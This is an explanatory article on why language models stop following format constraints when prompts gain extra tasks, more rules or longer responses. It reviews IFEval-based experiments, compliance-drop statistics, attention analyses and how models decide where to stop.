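# Distractor tasks and context pressure in language models: how added content weakens earlier instructions

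## How instructions guide a response, and what can interfere

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a user's prompt by continuing the text. Prompts often contain a task, such as writing a song or summarising an article, and rules about the form of the answer, such as ending with a certain phrase, using no commas or replying only in German. Models usually follow these rules when the prompt contains little else. They follow them less often when the prompt includes other material or the response grows long, even though the rules are still in the text the model works from.

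The failure causes the most trouble when software processes the model's output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes developers whose applications use the output directly and typically need it in a precise format. A program that expects one exact string often can't ignore an extra sentence after the requested ending, as a person can.

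### Tokens, messages and the context window

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build a vocabulary of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models*. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. Replacing dc with e then gives ede. Applied to a large body of English, the procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

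The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it writes, including the response so far. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists everything that takes up room: standing instructions, every message, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the results those tools return, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Windows have grown from 4,096 tokens, a few pages, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to a million tokens in Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. A 20-token rule fills about 0.5% of the smaller window and 0.002% of the larger one.

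Chat models receive this text in labelled messages. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI itself, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has run. (Elsewhere, "system message" or "system prompt" usually means the application builder's standing instructions.) When instructions conflict, one from a higher role overrides one from a lower role, and a later one overrides an earlier one in the same role. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. This is the intended behaviour, which OpenAI concedes its production models do not yet fully match.

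### One token at a time

Given everything in the window, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1})$$

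In a chat response, the sequence starts with the prompt, which stays fixed, and the model generates the rest one token at a time. The software can pick the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In both cases, tokens already written don't change.

An instruction such as "Use no commas" works only by making commas less probable at each step. It is part of the same context as all the other text, and no separate component enforces it. The response also becomes part of that context as the model writes it, so it influences later tokens. When the model writes the 500th token of a song, the preceding text might consist of 30 tokens of prompt and 499 tokens of song.

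Nearly all the leading models let earlier text influence later text through a mechanism called attention. For each position $k$ in the text, the model computes a score $s_{k,l}$ for every position $l$ it can draw on, which in a text generator means the position itself and those before it. The scores depend on matrices learned in training, and the model turns them into weights:

$$a_{k,l} = \frac{\exp(s_{k,l})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{k,j})}$$

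The weights for a given position are all positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over positions, as Baptista and colleagues point out. Position $k$ receives an average of the rest of the text under that distribution. A large model runs many such calculations, called attention heads, side by side in each of many layers. The attention share of an instruction is the fraction of one head's weight that falls on the instruction's tokens. Since the total is fixed, any weight on new tokens comes from the old ones. The old tokens don't necessarily lose equal amounts, or much, because the exponential lets a single high-scoring token keep most of the weight among thousands of others.

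The model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the response ends when the software picks it. The model assigns this token a probability at every step, as it does every other token. To follow a rule about the last words of a response, the model therefore has to write the required words and then make the end-of-sequence token more probable than any other.

### Constraints that a program can check

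Here, a constraint is an instruction about the form or conduct of a response that someone can check without judging how well the task was done. For example, a prompt might ask for a song that ends with "Peace!", uses no commas, and is entirely in capital letters. The song is the task, and the ending is a terminal constraint, which the response must meet at its end. The ban on commas is an avoidance constraint, which forbids something throughout the response. The capital letters are a global constraint, which applies to the whole response.

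These kinds of constraint overlap. A ban on commas is both global and avoidant. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) classifies "wrap your entire response in quotation marks" as structural, but the rule is also partly terminal because the closing mark must come last. The labels are still useful because the constraints fail in different ways. A comma anywhere in the response breaks the ban, but whether the song ends correctly depends only on its last few tokens and on the model stopping there.

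The song prompt comes from IFEval, the benchmark behind much of this research. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. A program gives the same result every time, while human raters are slow and expensive and a model acting as judge makes its own errors. To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. One of the resulting prompts is for a strange rap song about Alexander the Great becoming king of Macedon, which must finish with "Peace!" and no words after it.

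Zhou and colleagues score each response in two ways. The strict check runs the program on the unedited response, which can fail a response that followed the instruction. For example, if a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and it bolds the phrase, the asterisks prevent a plain text match. The loose check therefore also tries removing the asterisks, the first line (in case it says "Sure, here it is:"), and the last line (in case it says "Hope it helps."), in every combination. Including the original, this makes eight versions, and the response passes if any of them does.

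The loose check errs in the other direction, passing some responses that break the instruction, as its designers acknowledge. An over-long response can meet a word limit once its first line is removed. For a required ending, the loose check allows exactly one extra line after it. "Peace!" followed by "Hope you like it!" fails the strict check and passes the loose one, while "Peace!" followed by a five-line summary of something else fails both. Strict scores are safer for required endings, where the question is whether any text follows the ending.

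Even with nothing added, models in 2023 were well short of perfect:

| Model (2023) | Single constraints met, strict | All constraints in the prompt met, strict | Single constraints met, loose | All constraints in the prompt met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.57% | 76.89% | 85.37% | 79.30% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 55.76% | 43.07% | 59.11% | 46.95% |

Adherence, also called compliance, is the share of responses that satisfy a constraint. Joint compliance is the share that satisfy every constraint in the prompt, so it cannot exceed adherence to the hardest one. Researchers still use IFEval. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on it and on IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of constraint. The paper also uses FollowBench, where a language model judges whether responses follow instructions that code cannot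 verify. The programmatic checks don't measure quality, so a badly written song passes a check for the closing word "Peace!" if it ends with that word.

### The compliance drop

Because adherence is imperfect to begin with, a failure after someone adds material to a prompt proves little by itself. The model might have failed anyway. Mittal, whose experiments append an unrelated question to IFEval prompts, subtracts one rate from the other:

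$$\Delta = \mathrm{CR}(I) - \mathrm{CR}(I + T)$$

Here $\mathrm{CR}$ is the compliance rate, $I$ is the instruction in its original prompt, and $T$ is the added task. If 90% of songs end correctly when the prompt asks only for a song, and 75% do when it also asks for something else, the compliance drop is 15 percentage points. A negative value means compliance rose. The same subtraction works for any other kind of added material.

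Mittal calls this number the "forgetting delta", a name borrowed from research on human memory. The plainer term is better, because the subtraction counts failures but doesn't show what caused them. The number is also a net figure, so responses that newly pass cancel out responses that newly fail. If models rarely follow an instruction to begin with, compliance can't fall much, so a small drop can reflect either low initial compliance or an instruction that holds up well under added content.

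It can also be unclear how much of the output an instruction covers. The Alexander prompt requires *the song* to end with "Peace!", but the checker looks at the end of the whole output. If the user adds a second request and the model answers it after ending the song with "Peace!", the checker records a failure. The prompt's ban on further words supports that result, but a sensible person could have done the same as the model, so part of a measured drop may come from different interpretations of what the instruction covers.

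### What can come between an instruction and the response

With the song prompt as the example, the added material can take these forms:

- A second task. The user also wants an arithmetic problem solved. When the extra task has nothing to do with the earlier instruction, it is a distractor task.
- Irrelevant text. Several paragraphs about shipping insurance sit in the prompt and call for no action at all.
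- A long document that the task does need, such as a biography of Alexander to draw on for the lyrics.
- The model's own output. This includes the verses already written and, in a reasoning model, the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes for itself before it answers.
- Earlier turns. The user set the rule in the first message of a conversation and asks for the song in the thirtieth.
- Stray instructions. The biography contains study questions, one of which reads "List three causes of the war with Persia." The user never meant it as a request, but it has the form of one.

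In practice these occur together. If the user also asks for a summary of a news article after the song, the prompt gains a second task and a good deal of text, and the response gains a summary between "Peace!" and the point where the response stops. If adherence falls, any of these three changes could be responsible. An experiment can attribute the drop to one of them only if it varies that one and holds the others constant, which many experiments don't do.

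### Present in the window, and still ignored

In all of these cases, the instruction remains in the context window word for word while the model writes, so the effect differs from several more ordinary failures.

The simplest kind of interference is truncation. OpenAI warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, the application drops part of the history, keeping what is newest and most relevant, and the user may not notice. Anthropic says that chat interfaces such as its own can discard the oldest material first. Its developer platform also offers compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary so that work can continue. If an instruction was discarded or left out of the summary, the model no longer has it. When a model stops following its opening instructions in a long chat, that is weak evidence of any other cause until someone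 has checked that the instructions were still there.

Models can also miss a fact buried in a long document, and Anthropic uses the name "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the context window fills. Mittal argues that losing a constraint is a different failure because the instruction stays fully visible throughout. A buried fact is fully visible too, so better support for the distinction is that Mittal's prompts are short, averaging under 900 tokens even in the longest condition, and keep the instruction in a fixed, prominent place. The tasks also differ, because a question about a buried fact contains words that point toward the answer, whereas a model writing the last verse of a song has to apply a rule about the final word at the right moment without a question to prompt it. Both abilities depend on attention, though, so a shared mechanism is quite possible.

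A model is sometimes right to drop an instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message can supersede an earlier one by contradicting it or by changing the subject so that it no longer applies. For example, someone who asks for a song that ends with "Peace!" and twenty messages later wants help with a tax form presumably doesn't want the tax advice to end that way. Under the same rules, when it is unclear whether an earlier message still applies, the model should lean toward treating it as relevant. Researchers who test models on long conversations therefore have to make clear that the instruction still applies, or they will score a model as failing when it had good reason to drop the instruction.

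"Context pressure" is a loose name for the combined influence of everything else in the context window, including the model's own output, on what the model writes next. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and they use "pressure" inconsistently. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) separates the pressure that a prompt applies through urgent commands or invented emergencies from "agentic pressure", which builds up during a task as following the rules becomes slower, costlier or impossible. Neither quite describes the song example, where nobody urges the model to skip "Peace!" and writing it takes only a few tokens. Experimenters can measure narrower quantities: the number of tokens added, the number of tasks, the share of attention on the instruction, and the share of responses that still comply.

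## What an added task does to an earlier instruction

A second request is the easiest addition to study, because an experimenter can attach the same one to any prompt without changing the original wording. Mittal did this with 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 constraint types. Each prompt contained a task and a constraint, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then appended "Additionally, please also complete the following:" and one of six tasks from standard benchmarks: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school arithmetic problems.

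The experiment used OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. All three came out in 2024 or 2025 and are far behind today's best models, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. Mittal ran the experiment three times, using the same 90 prompts but drawing new questions each time, and scored the responses with IFEval's strict check. The first row below gives compliance with nothing added, and the other rows give the drop in percentage points.

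| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adherence) | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 3.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Multiple-choice question | 4.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| One arithmetic problem | 2.5 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 15.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 19.5 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| News article to summarise | 8.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

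Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, by 1.1 to 19.5 points. (The range in the paper's abstract, 2–21%, doesn't match these results.)

Many of the individual drops are statistically weak. Mittal used McNemar's test, which compares the number of responses that newly fail with the number that newly pass. Ten of the 18 drops are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (five for DeepSeek, three for Llama and two for o4-mini), but the largest drop in the table, o4-mini's 19.5 points, is not (p = 0.070). With 18 tests, some should look significant by chance, and Mittal did not correct for that. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 18, which leaves five significant drops, three of them DeepSeek's. The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the three runs gave 270 separate outcomes. The runs used the same 90 prompts, and a model that fails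 on a prompt in one run will often fail on it in the next.

More arithmetic didn't always mean lower compliance. DeepSeek complied in 78.5% of responses with one problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five, and Llama's compliance also rose at three problems and fell at five. This could be noise. The reported intervals imply about 270 responses per model with one problem, 90 with three and only 54 with five, where the steepest drops in the table occur. DeepSeek's interval for three problems runs from 76.7% to 91.1%, which includes its one-problem rate. Mittal also subtracts the five-problem rate from a baseline over all 90 prompts, so if the 54 responses cover a harder mix of constraints, part of the drop comes from that mix.

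These failures aren't caused by long context. The news articles had only 600 to 1,000 tokens, and five arithmetic problems weakened the earlier instruction more in all three models, though the prompt was less than half as long. Response length is a more likely explanation. Responses averaged 538 tokens with nothing added, 629 with an article to summarise and 1,150 with five problems. Mittal had no condition that asked for one longer answer instead of two, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a second task from the effect of writing more.

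### How the responses failed

To see what went wrong, Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model got the added task right but broke a constraint that it had met without the added task, and sorted them into five types:

| Mittal's label | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | 55 | The model kept the rule in the first task and broke it in the second |
| Structural abandonment | 51 | The first answer had the required format and the second had another |
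| Terminal omission | 44 | The required ending appeared partway through, and more text followed |
| Spatial compartmentalisation | 19 | A rule for the whole response governed only one part of it |
| Content or length | 18 | A required element was missing, or the length was wrong |

The "Peace!" song, whose required ending came before a summary of a news article, belongs to the 44 terminal omissions.

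In a typical domain shift, the prompt asked DeepSeek to rewrite "A bust of a man with a beard and mustache" in a more sophisticated way, without using commas in the response, and then to work out how many players two baseball teams had between them. The rewritten sentence had no commas. The arithmetic was correct (33 players), but its short explanation contained two commas, both where English normally uses them.

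In a case of structural abandonment, o4-mini had to give exactly three names for a black and white dog as bullet points. It listed Oreo, Panda and Domino, then solved a problem about balloons and showed its working as four dashed list items. The checker counted seven list items and failed the response.

Some of the 187 cases use a different prompt layout, in which the constraint comes before a single task and a reminder comes after it. In one, Llama had to name the housing of a ship's compass and answer only in capital letters. It wrote nearly everything in capitals but twice wrote "Binnacle" with lowercase letters. Mittal classifies this case as domain shift too, although the prompt contained only one task.

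The selection also leaves out every response in which the model got the added task wrong, and signs of overload would be most likely to appear in those responses.

### Forgotten, or read more narrowly

Mittal describes these failures as forgetting and compares them with lapses in prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later, such as passing on a message. People forget such intentions more often when they are busy with a demanding task.

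A simpler explanation for 114 of the 187 cases (the structural, terminal and compartmentalised ones) is that the instruction was ambiguous, as in the "Peace!" prompt, and the model may have read the constraint as covering only the task it came with. The dog names are the clearest example. The prompt asked for three *names* in bullet points and the response gave them, so the model doesn't seem to have forgotten anything.

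The objection is weaker where the wording is explicit. One prompt told DeepSeek to wrap its "entire response" in double quotation marks. DeepSeek wrapped the speech that the prompt asked for but put a trivia answer outside the quotation marks, on a separate line below. A reader could defend that only by ignoring the word "entire". The comma ban, which covered "your response", falls in between, so the narrow reading might also account for some of the 55 domain shifts, though it can't account for "Binnacle".

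*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits each constraint into its scope (which parts of the response it governs), its target (what to measure there) and its range (which values pass). A scope can be the whole response, every unit of some kind, a position such as the opening, or whichever parts meet a condition, such as the sentences that contain a keyword. Mittal's checkers applied every constraint to the whole response, although the IFEval prompts were written for a single task and often left the scope unstated. Wen and colleagues add that existing methods for building training data mostly do the same, so models may have had little practice working out what a rule covers when a prompt contains two tasks.

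When a prompt does spell out the scope, strong models cope well with extra demands. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to draft documents from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, only the history section has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. They held the number of constraints on one section fixed and added constraints to the others. With each step up in load, the fixed section's score fell by an average of 0.4% to 1.5% in four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the much smaller GPT-5 nano, it fell by 5.5%. Other sections of the same document aren't an unrelated task, but if adding any demand at all were enough to weaken an earlier instruction, the leading models should have lost more than this.

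Scores were lower when constraints applied to the whole document than when they applied to sections. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 with whole-document constraints and 0.96 with section constraints, and no model scored above 0.85 on any set of whole-document tasks. Goldstein and colleagues note that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because all the constraints in a whole-document task apply to the same text. Wen and colleagues found the opposite order in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which did best with whole-response constraints and worst with nested ones, such as a rule about the final sentence of every paragraph. Stating a constraint's scope removes an ambiguity, but some scopes are still hard to satisfy.

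### Competition inside the model

Mittal's explanation is that the task and the constraint compete. At every token, a model computes hidden states, long lists of numbers from which it derives the probabilities for the next token. Mittal suggests that when the task is complex, information about it dominates these states, so the constraint has less influence on which token the model picks. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment recorded only the finished responses, not the hidden states.

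A narrow reading of the rule and competition both predict that compliance falls when someone adds a task, so the drop alone favours neither. Changes to the experiment could separate them:

- Say outright that the rule covers both answers. If the models had misread the scope, most of the drop should disappear. If the second task crowds out the rule, much of it should remain.
- Run the checker on the first answer alone. Misread scope predicts a near-perfect pass rate there. Competition predicts some failures in the first answer too, since the second task is already in the context while the model writes it.
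- Make the second task harder while keeping its answer the same length. Difficulty should matter under competition and make no difference to a model that has set the rule aside.

Looking at the hidden states would give limited help in telling apart a rule that the model treats as irrelevant to the second task and a rule that the task has crowded out, because both could leave a weak trace.

The existing results give mixed support to the overload explanation. A single trivia question lowered DeepSeek's score by 6.3 points, though recalling one fact is a light load. For both DeepSeek and o4-mini, a multiple-choice question lowered scores slightly more than an arithmetic problem, which Mittal had ranked as harder. Those results fit misread scope, or the mere presence of a second answer, better than overload. Five problems lowered scores the most in every model, as competition predicts, but five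 worked solutions also give a model more text in which to break a rule.

A more modest kind of competition, between the rule and the model's writing habits, looks plausible whatever the answer. Arithmetic explanations normally contain commas, worked steps normally form lists, and "Binnacle" is far more common in training text than "BINNACLE". The rule has to outweigh those habits at particular tokens, and a second task can bring in habits that the first one didn't. If so, the kind of text the added task calls for should matter more than its difficulty. Mittal's design can't separate the two, because each level of difficulty came with its own kind of text.

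Misread scope probably explains a good part of the measured drop, especially among the structural and terminal failures. Enough other cases remain that an added task can plausibly weaken a rule the model has understood, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

### Several constraints at once

A prompt can also add constraints instead of tasks, and real prompts often contain many. Mittal tested this with a request for a short paragraph on a neutral topic, such as the history of bridges, plus one, two, three or five constraints from a pool of 11 types that mostly combine without conflict. Some prompts also contained arithmetic problems. This table shows joint compliance in prompts without a reminder:

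| Constraints | o4-mini, no problems | o4-mini, three problems | DeepSeek, no problems | DeepSeek, three problems | Llama, no problems | Llama, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

Mittal ran this experiment once, with ten prompts per combination, so one response can move a figure by ten percentage points. That is presumably why DeepSeek appears to do better with three constraints than with two. But the overall fall is too large to dismiss as noise, at least for o4-mini and DeepSeek.

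Much of it is simple arithmetic, though. If a response meets each of $N$ constraints with probability $p$, and a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, the probability of meeting all of them is

$$P(\text{all } N) = p^N$$

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will satisfy five constraints at once 77% of the time and ten at once 60% of the time. So a fall in joint compliance doesn't by itself mean that constraints interfere with one another.

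Mittal's results come close to this prediction. In the stacking experiment, the average pass rate per constraint type was about 86% for o4-mini, 92% for DeepSeek and 98% for Llama. Raising those rates to the fifth power gives predicted joint compliance with five constraints of 46%, 64% and 91%. The observed rates, averaged over all levels of arithmetic and both reminder settings, were 48%, 62% and 83%. Only Llama fell noticeably short. The comparison is rough, because the pass rates themselves come partly from the prompts with five constraints, but any special interference effect appears to be small.

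Larger experiments suggest that each constraint also becomes less reliable as others are added. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, kept 216 writing tasks fixed and gave each between one and ten compatible instructions. This avoids a weakness of IFEval, where prompts with more instructions also have different tasks. In one set of results, joint compliance was 57.4% with five instructions and 21.3% with ten. If compliance with each instruction is independent of the others, those figures correspond to about 89.5% and 85.7% per instruction. The 36-point drop in joint compliance therefore reflects a drop of about four points in individual reliability, compounded over twice as many instructions.

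(Checking by program matters a great deal here. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge compliance instead, it passed 65.7% of the responses with ten instructions, three times the true share.)

The drop in reliability per rule is clearer with long lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules stayed the same throughout, including an exact closing sentence and a paragraph count, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of responses with ten rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, no model exceeded 2%. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept the per-rule reliability implied by its ten-rule result, about 99.4%, then 60% of its 160 responses with 80 rules should have been perfect. The added rules were easier than the fixed ones on average, so harder rules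 can't explain the drop.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether constraints fail independently. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. The average pass rate per constraint was about 72% with one constraint, and each further constraint reduced it to 92.2% of its previous value. The correlation between failures, which is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together, averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints. The few strongly linked pairs mostly depended on the same feature of the text. A response with the wrong number of sentences, for example, fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count. There was little sign of one constraint displacing another.

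The assumption that constraints are met independently is easy to misapply to pooled data. With eight constraints, the models in Vasileva's study met about 41% of individual constraints. Under independence, the expected rate of meeting all eight would be 0.41 to the eighth power, or less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of responses did so. The rates differ because the 41% averages over strong and weak models, and easy and hard constraints. For example, if one model meets 80% of individual constraints and another meets 2%, their average is 41%. The stronger model meets all eight about 17% of the time, so roughly 8% of the two models' combined responses do. The formula works for one model with constraints of similar difficulty, but applying it to a pooled average can give a result that is wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

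The number of instructions a model can follow at once varies between these studies. GPT-5.5, the best model in Vasileva's study, satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed ten of Eliav's rules at once in 94% of responses. The studies differ in both the models and the rules they used. Vasileva's rules include avoiding a letter of the alphabet throughout and writing a sentence that correctly reports its own word count, whereas most of Eliav's concern single words.

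*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) criticizes the whole literature on the grounds that counting instructions doesn't measure load when they differ in difficulty. Kutomanov instead used identical rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so that every occurrence of a word could be scored separately as a pass or fail. Over 642,430 such trials, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. The figure fell to 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace, so capacity depended on how often the model had to apply the rules. The study tested one small, older model on a task with no practical use, so it is useful as a method of measurement but not as a limit to plan around.

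### When the constraint harms the task

Conversely, an instruction about form can make the model worse at the task. In Mittal's most dramatic result, o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy falls from 93% on one problem without a formatting constraint to 27% on three problems with the constraint. Mittal never measured three problems without a constraint, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the extra problems.

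Extra problems can lower accuracy by themselves. *REST* (2025) tested models on several problems in a single prompt, with no formatting constraint. One 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 98.21% of pre-calculus problems given one at a time and 90.71% at the benchmark's stress level nine. This 7.5-point loss is real but much smaller than 66 points.

Two features of Mittal's setup might account for more of the fall. The first is the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which for o4-mini includes the hidden reasoning before the answer, so three problems could exhaust it. But accuracy was twice as high, at 54%, when the same prompts had five problems, which a token limit should have hurt more. Also, 95.6% of the three-problem responses met their formatting constraint, which would be surprising if many had been cut off early. The second feature is the scoring program, which takes the last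 number in the response as the answer. This works for one problem but is unreliable for three, particularly if the format puts something after the solutions. The 27% accuracy can't support a claim about formatting until someone runs the missing condition.

The fair comparison is between one problem without a constraint and one problem with it. Here o4-mini's score fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, DeepSeek's from 87.8% to 84.4% and Llama's from 94.4% to 83.3%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, and trivia accuracy hardly changed. These losses are moderate, and the scoring may have added to them. For example, the scoring program may fall back on the first capital letter from A to D as the answer to a multiple-choice question, which is unreliable when the constraint requires or forbids capitals.

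*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study designed to test this effect, also found that models solved fewer tasks when constraints were added. The researchers gave 21 models problems in mathematics and programming, and questions that require combining several facts. For each model, they kept only the tasks it solved and derived constraints from its correct answers. If an answer had 20 sentences and never used the word "metal", the new prompt might ask for at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". The model had already produced a correct answer that met these constraints, so they shouldn't have made the task harder. The researchers added five such constraints to each task and measured the share of tasks that the model still solved, which they call SUSTAINSCORE.

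Every model lost some performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the most, an average of 91.4%, and many models with about 32 to 72 billion parameters kept between 65% and 82%. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs belonging to three people. It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46 and wrote a long, well-organised explanation as the constraints required, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

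Models that scored high on following instructions still solved fewer tasks when constraints were added. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of constraints on IFEval, but when constraints were added to programming tasks it had previously solved, it solved only 50.8% of them again. In a separate test with one to 16 required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average and solved about 84% of the mathematics problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

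The true effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because any change to a prompt will turn some correct answers into wrong ones. To control for this, Qi and colleagues padded the mathematics problems to the length of the constrained prompts, without adding any constraint, and tested six models. The models solved an average of 94.6% of the padded problems and 89.4% of the constrained ones. About half of the loss therefore appeared without any constraint, although Qi and colleagues call that drop negligible. The experiment starts from tasks that the model has just solved, including some that it only barely solves, and a reworded prompt is enough to lose those. That leaves a drop of about five percentage points from the constraints themselves, in mathematics and for these six models. Putting the constraints first, or telling the model to put the correct solution first, didn't reliably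 remove it.

The losses were larger in programming, but part of them came from added constraints that conflicted with the required output. One task specified the name of a function, and an added constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put "close" into the function's name, so the logic was correct but the program no longer had the required function. Constraints that are less likely to conflict with the task can have little effect. Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules to programming problems, such as a licence notice or a maximum line length, and the share of programs that passed all their tests stayed fairly stable.

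Qi and colleagues also looked at attention, in seven models solving mathematics problems. At each step of writing, for each attention head in the last four layers, they took the smallest set of tokens $T$ that together received half of the head's attention. They then compared the share of constraint tokens in that set with their share of the whole context:

$$c = \frac{|T \cap S| \,/\, |T|}{|S| \,/\, N}$$

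Here $S$ is the set of constraint tokens and $N$ is the number of tokens in the context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are no more common among the heavily attended tokens than elsewhere. Incorrect answers had *higher* scores than correct ones at most steps, and the gap widened toward the end.

This fits the competition hypothesis, with the constraint drawing attention away from the task. It also means more attention to an instruction isn't always better. But the result is a correlation, and a model might return to the constraints because it is already going wrong. The score is also biased upward for longer responses, because constraint tokens make up a smaller share of the context and the same attention to them yields a higher score. If wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, that alone could produce some of the gap. To show that attention to the constraints causes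 the errors, experimenters would have to reduce it directly and see whether the answers improve.

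## Why responses run past a required ending

A response follows a rule about its last words only if it stops right after those words. The rap about Alexander the Great contained its required ending, "Peace!", and broke the rule only because o4-mini kept writing after it.

### How a model stops

If $p_t(\text{end})$ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step $t$, the response stops at exactly that step only if the software passes over the token at every earlier step and picks it at this one:

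$$P(\text{stop at } t) = p_t(\text{end}) \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \bigl(1 - p_s(\text{end})\bigr)$$

Statisticians use the same form for survival times and call $p_t$ the hazard, the chance that something ends now given that it hasn't ended yet. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this to language models, with tokens in place of time. Responses to the same prompt can vary widely in where they stop. In three attempts at one number theory problem, Qwen3-8B finished with the right answer after 1,478 tokens, with a wrong one after 3,032, and was still calculating when it hit the 4,096-token limit.

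An unfinished task can make a model less likely to stop at a required ending. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the end-of-sequence token has almost no probability until the song is complete. If the prompt asks only for a song, the token's probability right after "Peace!" might be 0.95, so 95% of responses stop there. If the prompt also asks for a summary, the response is still incomplete at "Peace!" Models learn from examples in which the response usually covers everything the user asked for, so the probability of ending there might be only 0.02. Then 98% of responses continue, and the probability becomes high again only after the summary.

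With greedy decoding, which Mittal used for DeepSeek and Llama, the response stops at the first step where the end-of-sequence token is the most probable token. A modest fall in its probability can therefore make every response run on. Mittal recorded only the finished text, so the fall in probability after "Peace!" is an inference. Because both models have public weights, anyone could check this by comparing the probability of ending right after "Peace!" with and without the request for a summary.

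Older research makes the inference plausible. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, imagine training data that contains both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model trained on it may or may not stop after "boy". If it continues, the probability of ending has to drop sharply and recover only at the end of the longer sentence. They proved that for a pair of texts like this, the best-fitting probability of ending doesn't simply rise with length. They also point out that joining any two texts creates such a pair, and a song followed by a summary is one. (Their own concern was models that never stop. An earlier fix had forced the probability of ending to rise at every step, which doesn't suit natural language.)

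A model's ability to stop at the right point is also partly separate from its ability to choose what to write. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained small networks on strings of nested brackets, with or without an end-of-sequence token, and tested them on strings about ten times longer. Networks trained without the token scored 86% to 98% on choosing the right closing bracket, and those trained with it scored 60% to 68%. Learning to predict the end had apparently made the networks track their position in the string, which failed beyond the lengths they had trained on. A simple classifier could identify where a long string could end from the hidden states with 92% to 100% accuracy, even in networks trained without the token, so a network can evidently represent possible endings without being trained to stop.

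Training also sets how readily a model stops. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) took image-captioning models that had learned from short captions and trained them further solely to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token. On one dataset, one model's captions grew from about 10 words to 29 and included more relevant details, but also more invented ones. Blocking the token entirely produced 36-word captions that were much less coherent. The paper also cites the opposite problem in models that learned from long captions, which keep writing after covering everything relevant.

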